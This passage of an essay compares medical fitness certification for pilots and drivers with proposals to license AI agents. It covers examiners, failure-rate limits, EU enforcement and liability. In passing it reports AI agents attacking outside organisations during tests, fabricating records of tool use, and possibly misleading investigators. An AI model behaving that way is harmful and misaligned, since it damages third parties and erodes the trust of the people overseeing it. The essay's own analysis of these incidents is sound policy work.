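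An AI system would first pass a national board examination in each area of competence, then do a supervised "residency" at an accredited centre. Its licence would state what it may do, for which patients and how independently. Each hospital could narrow those privileges or switch the system off. The system would take updated tests every year, and its clinical results would go to a licensing board. The board would investigate complaints and could put a system on probation, order changes or revoke its licence.

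Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. The AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. After a supervised period, it would get a licence for one or two years. Bergman told Penn LDI that a new federal office, funded by fees from developers, should run the scheme. He also argued that reviewing the underlying model is not enough, because the risk to patients depends on where and how a clinic uses it.

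For agents in general, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an outside body issue certificates. The developer would submit a working agent with evidence that it acts no more independently than a stated level. The certificate would therefore limit how much the agent does without people, but would not show that it acts safely.

### What a medical certificate would add

Suppose the company with the invoice agent applied for a licence modelled on these clinical proposals. Examiners would test whether the agent could match invoices to contracts and spot a fraudulent supplier, and would pass it if it did at least as well as a typical clerk. They would test the same skills again a year later. The agent could pass every test and still empty the wrong account once in 10,000 runs.

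A certificate modelled on medical certification would add a limit on how often the agent may make a serious misstep over a stated number of runs, along with the evidence supporting that figure. The defence proposal has room for such a limit, because a dependability claim can include a failure rate. The clinical proposals come closest when they call for reports of real results, but a board reading those reports would still need to know what rate was too high.

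Comparing exam scores with the human median does not provide that number. Many people who score below the median become safe doctors, partly because a medical school has already watched them for years. An AI system may score higher than nearly all human candidates and still make a mistake that no medical student would make.

The medical system also lets an authority suspend someone without blaming them. A pilot who faints at home is temporarily unfit from that moment, even though nobody has complained and the pilot has broken no rule. In Bressman's scheme, the board's powers to stop a system are disciplinary. A developer that found a new fault in its own logs could instead have a duty to suspend the affected privilege at once, and could regain it by showing that it had fixed the fault. The suspension would still cost money, so some developers might keep quiet, as some pilots do. But they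 would have less reason to hide a fault if the suspension carried no accusation of misconduct.

### The objections to licensing

The broadest objection is that no finite test can certify a system that keeps changing. In *Certified Uncertain*, an essay published in September 2026 by the Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, Depp argues that tests can find faults but can't prove that none remain. Users will combine a model with data, tools and instructions that no examiner foresaw. Depp's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Outside investigators read about 1,300 long transcripts and found that about 7 per cent contained fabricated records of tool use. After six days on site, they could give only preliminary answers.

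Depp is right that testing can't prove a negative, but a limit like the 1 per cent rule doesn't require such proof. Tate and colleagues describe a licence as adequate assurance for a purpose, not proof beyond all doubt. A finite test can support a claim that one version of an agent makes serious mistakes in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs of one kind of work. Depp's objection does defeat a certificate that says only "safe". It is also very strong where a single failure would be a catastrophe, because nobody can do enough runs to set a useful limit.

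Depp would replace the licence with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Customers, auditors and insurers could challenge it, and the developer would keep it up to date. This is nearly the same document as the defence researchers' dependability case. The dispute is over whether anyone should have the power to refuse permission. Depp would leave that to buyers, who can demand audits or buy elsewhere. But a company attacked by someone else's agent may have no contract with the developer in which to demand safeguards. It can sue afterwards, if it can trace the agent and the developer can pay.

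Depp also worries that companies would use a licence to protect themselves from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred injured patients from suing under state law over its approved design and labelling. A legislature can avoid this by stating in law that a certificate is no defence in court, just as a valid driving licence is no defence to a claim over a crash.

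Licences can also protect established companies from competitors. Several comments on AI accountability submitted to NTIA, a US government agency, opposed mandatory licensing, and one warned of a "regulatory moat" around large companies. An example from aviation medicine is the American age limit for pilots, which the head of an airline requested after a dispute with older captains.

The size of the barrier depends on the threshold. The original invoice agent had a misstep rate of 1 in 10,000 and caused one harmful event in 10 million runs. Its developer needed about 30,000 clean runs to demonstrate that misstep rate. A start-up whose customers made only 100,000 runs a year could have a misstep rate of 1 in 100 and still cause one harmful event a year. It would need about 300 clean runs to demonstrate its rate, so a limit on yearly harm per company would favour small firms.

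That would be unfair to the people harmed, though. A hundred such start-ups would together make as many runs as the large company and cause a hundred times as much harm. A regulator who cared about the total would have to apply the same rate per run to everyone, so the start-up would also need 30,000 clean runs. At a dollar a run, most companies could afford that. If 3 million runs were required, the cost would be a barrier, and a publicly funded test centre might be the only way to lower it.

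According to GRIP, developers of medical agents are lobbying for a national licence because they find state-by-state approval slow. Avoiding fifty sets of rules is reason enough to want one, though the developers may also be trying to keep out smaller rivals. Bauranov points out in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* that aircraft manufacturers asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s because people were afraid to buy tickets. Congress passed them in 1926, and the accident rate in the 1930s was about a tenth of what it had been. Better aircraft presumably account for part of the fall, but the rules were not bad just because the manufacturers had an interest in them.

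The incumbents may also be human practitioners. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for licensing medical AI, includes a finding that states must not use regulation to protect the incomes of human practitioners. This finding guards against doctors on a licensing board voting to keep out a competitor. It could also give a developer grounds to challenge a justified refusal, so the board would need to publish its evidence for refusing.

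### Applicant, examiner and authority

Medical certification divides the work between an applicant, an examiner and an authority, who have different interests. The division is imperfect, because pilots usually choose and pay their own examiners, but the authority can withdraw an examiner's approval. AI developers mostly fill all three roles themselves.

| | British airline pilot | British lorry driver | General-purpose AI model in the EU |
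|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Law and UK CAA | Law and DVLA, with advice from medical panels | Law in broad terms, the developer in detail |
| Who examines | Aeromedical examiner | Almost any doctor | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Who decides before use | Examiner or UK CAA | DVLA | The developer |
| Who can stop it later | UK CAA | DVLA | European Commission |
| Where the applicant can object | Review by UK CAA | Court | EU courts |

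*How two medical systems and the EU's AI rules divide the work.*

Driverless cars in the United States are in much the same position as AI models. There are no federal rules on autonomy, so the companies decide when their vehicles are safe enough, according to Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025).

The Hugging Face inquiry shows how hard it is to find an independent examiner. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI invited the investigators and gave them about $400,000 in free credits for its own models. The investigators used one of those models to read the evidence, even though a version of it had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them.

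In August 2026 California's legislature passed SB 813, which would have a state agency certify independent organisations to test advanced models by January 2028. The UK CAA approves aeromedical examiners in a similar way. Certification would help to settle who is qualified, but an examiner whom the developer chooses and pays still has a reason to be lenient. Faegre Drinker (2026) describes reports that US officials have discussed a vetting body modelled on FINRA, which supervises brokerage firms and is funded by them. A levy on all developers would at least stop any one of them from rewarding a lenient examiner. Examiners would also need expertise, and Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, doubt whether a licensing board could easily acquire enough of it to judge medical AI.

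The European Union has gone furthest in creating an authority. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine a model with help from independent experts and require the developer to reduce a risk. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Office can order a model off the market in the most extreme case. The Office can also make a developer's promises binding. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

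Christoph described the office as seriously short of staff for this work. The office prefers to start with talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers these incidents.

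The exemption for unreleased agents is the largest gap between medical certification and proposed AI licensing. A pilot needs a medical certificate before flying solo in training, because a crash on a training flight can kill people on the ground. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did their damage during tests, before release, so a certificate required only for release would not have covered them.

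European rules also deal with one developer at a time. Bauranov argues that American regulators make the same mistake with robotaxis. In October 2023 a car from the company Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Eight months later a Waymo car hit a metal barrier and pushed it along the road into five parked vehicles. Bauranov wants the road safety agency to be able to order every operator to test for a fault found in one operator's cars, as the FAA does with aircraft. Doctors rarely need such a power, because one pilot's stroke is little evidence about another pilot's health. The power would suit AI agents well, since developers train their models in similar ways.

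Cruise's crash report omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. As the party seeking regulators' trust, the company had the same motive to withhold information as a pilot with a hidden illness.

### Eight drivers and the DVLA

Separating the examiner from the authority does not guarantee good decisions. In 2016 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about British government bodies, upheld eight complaints about how the DVLA had judged people's fitness to drive. The drivers had lost jobs, income and contact with friends, in some cases for years. The DVLA eventually reversed its decision and granted the licence in six cases.

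Mr R, a self-employed lorry driver, had gone back to work after recovering from a heart attack. The DVLA revoked his lorry licence in May 2011 because of a treadmill test result. The following March, his heart surgeon wrote that the result was a false positive. In April the DVLA decided to consult a specialist from one of its panels, but it did not do so until September. The specialist supported Mr R within a month, and he got a three-year licence about a year and a half after losing the old one.

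Mrs W had given up driving after a mini-stroke. When she took a driving assessment, the assessor noted small errors but considered her safe. The DVLA refused her a licence because it assumed, without checking, that a loss of vision had caused the errors. More than a year passed before she took a second assessment and got one. Another driver, Mr H, lost his licence for "persistent misuse of opiates" on the strength of one urine test, which can't show whether drug use is persistent. He paid for a hair test himself, and it found no opiates.

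The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman found that nobody was clearly responsible for the standards behind these cases. A panel chair said that setting standards and judging risk were policy decisions for the DVLA. But the DVLA's medical group left much of that work to the panels, and said that its decisions accounted for risk through the Canadian formula. That formula was based on Canadian accident data and meant for heart patients, and the ombudsman saw no evidence that anyone had checked whether it suited British roads or other illnesses.

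Eight complaints are too few to estimate how often the DVLA is wrong, since its medical group makes at least 600,000 decisions a year. According to Civil Service World, the DVLA pointed out that nine in ten drivers who report a condition keep their licence. That figure doesn't show whether the right drivers lost theirs. The transport department accepted most of the ombudsman's recommendations, but refused to produce new evidence-based standards or to look for other drivers who might have suffered in the same way.

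An AI regulator could easily repeat the confusion over standards. Outside testers might measure how often an agent misbehaves and leave the regulator to decide what rate is acceptable, while the regulator assumes that any model that passes their tests is acceptable. One named body should have to publish the limit, give its reasons, and respond to new evidence by a deadline, to avoid delays like the six months the surgeon's letter took to reach a specialist.

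An appeal corrects only wrongful refusals. Mrs W could fight one, but people who share the road with a driver wrongly passed as fit don't know there is a decision to challenge. A developer of AI agents with good lawyers would contest refusals, so the public would need someone who could contest approvals on its behalf.

### An applicant with no livelihood

A licensing authority weighs the danger a driver poses against what the driver would lose without a licence. Mr R's income and sense of who he was depended on his licence. Disabled people also have a right not to lose work because of assumptions about their condition. These interests are part of why a society lets people drive with a known risk of collapse.

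Drivers and pilots also risk their own lives, which gives most of them a strong reason to stop when they feel ill, though it didn't stop the Germanwings co-pilot. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents don't respond to career incentives or penalties as people do, so organisations can't rely on those incentives and penalties. Some human controls have a technical substitute, such as software that blocks a payment until a second party approves it, but the fear of prison or of a crash has none. Any deterrent therefore has to work on the developer or the customer.

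Unless AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, which is disputed, refusing a certificate to an agent does it no injustice. One simple way to see how this changes the burden of proof is to compare the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is unsafe, *H* the harm from passing an unsafe one, and *B* the loss from refusing a safe one. Passing the applicant has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. The authority should refuse when:

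p > B / (B + H)

If wrongly passing a driver is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing one (an invented ratio), the authority should refuse when it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the driver is unsafe. If wrongly refusing an AI agent is a tenth as bad as wrongly refusing the driver, and wrongly passing either is equally bad, the limit falls to about 1.1 per cent, so the developer has to bring much stronger evidence than the driver did.

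Refusing an agent can cause a large loss if its users need it. Bergman describes rural clinics that have lost most or all of their doctors, where patients wait weeks or drive for hours. Keeping a safe AI system out of such a clinic could do more harm than keeping one lorry driver off the road. In that case *B* is large again, and the formula does not justify being stricter with the machine. A stricter burden makes more sense for an agent that saves an accounts department some time.

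How much proof a regulator should demand also depends on who bears the risk. Bauranov cites research suggesting that people tolerate risks about 1,000 times higher when they choose them than when others impose them. A company that buys an invoice agent chooses the risk for itself but imposes it on suppliers, whose payments could go to a thief. The regulator could reasonably let the company risk its own money but demand much stronger proof that the agent will not harm outsiders.

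Developers often suggest testing instead whether the machine does better than a person. This test is hard to apply to rare harms. By February 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles with two deaths. At the US average of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.2. With so few deaths, Waymo's true rate could be a ninth of the human average or three times that average. A developer asked to prove that its cars kill fewer people would need a much longer record, and it can't build one without putting the cars on the road. Supervised starts and limits on where the cars may drive would let it start building that record before it has the proof.

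Putting the burden of proof on the developer is also practical. The developer has the model, the logs and the computers, so it can produce evidence far more easily than the regulator can. It can run an agent 30,000 times to show that it works, which Mr R could not do with his heart.

### Who pays when an agent does harm

An AI agent can lose its licence, but it cannot pay damages or go to prison as a driver who causes a crash can, so someone else has to bear the civil and criminal liability.

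Under Bressman's scheme, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable while the system had a restricted licence or did high-risk work. As the system became more independent, liability would move to the developer. Clinicians seem to agree. In a survey for *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), they assigned more liability to organisations than to individuals when an AI system prescribed without any review by a clinician. They accepted more liability themselves when the system displayed its uncertainty. Clinicians have an interest in limiting their own liability, but the principle is sensible because a doctor can't prevent an error they haven't been shown.

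Depp wants liability to follow control and fault in every case. A developer would be liable for misstating its test results, and a hospital would be liable for using a system outside its stated conditions. Depp opposes a special rule that would make developers pay regardless of fault, because it could discourage useful experiments as well as reckless ones. In the evidence Depp cites, medical device companies launched fewer new products in the years when they were being sued, but the lawsuits also led them to develop safer ones.

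A certificate would make fault easier to establish, because it records the conditions under which the developer said the agent would work. If the invoice agent pays a thief while the company follows those conditions, the supplier has a good claim against the developer. If the company has dismissed the clerk who was supposed to read the drafts, the claim is against the company.

A supplier who receives a fraudulent email from an AI agent first has to find out whose agent it was, and may have nothing like a car's number plate, which a police officer can trace. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that ties every agent to an identified person or company and records what the agent is authorized to do. The EU already has a register of high-risk AI systems and their providers, but most agents probably fall outside it.
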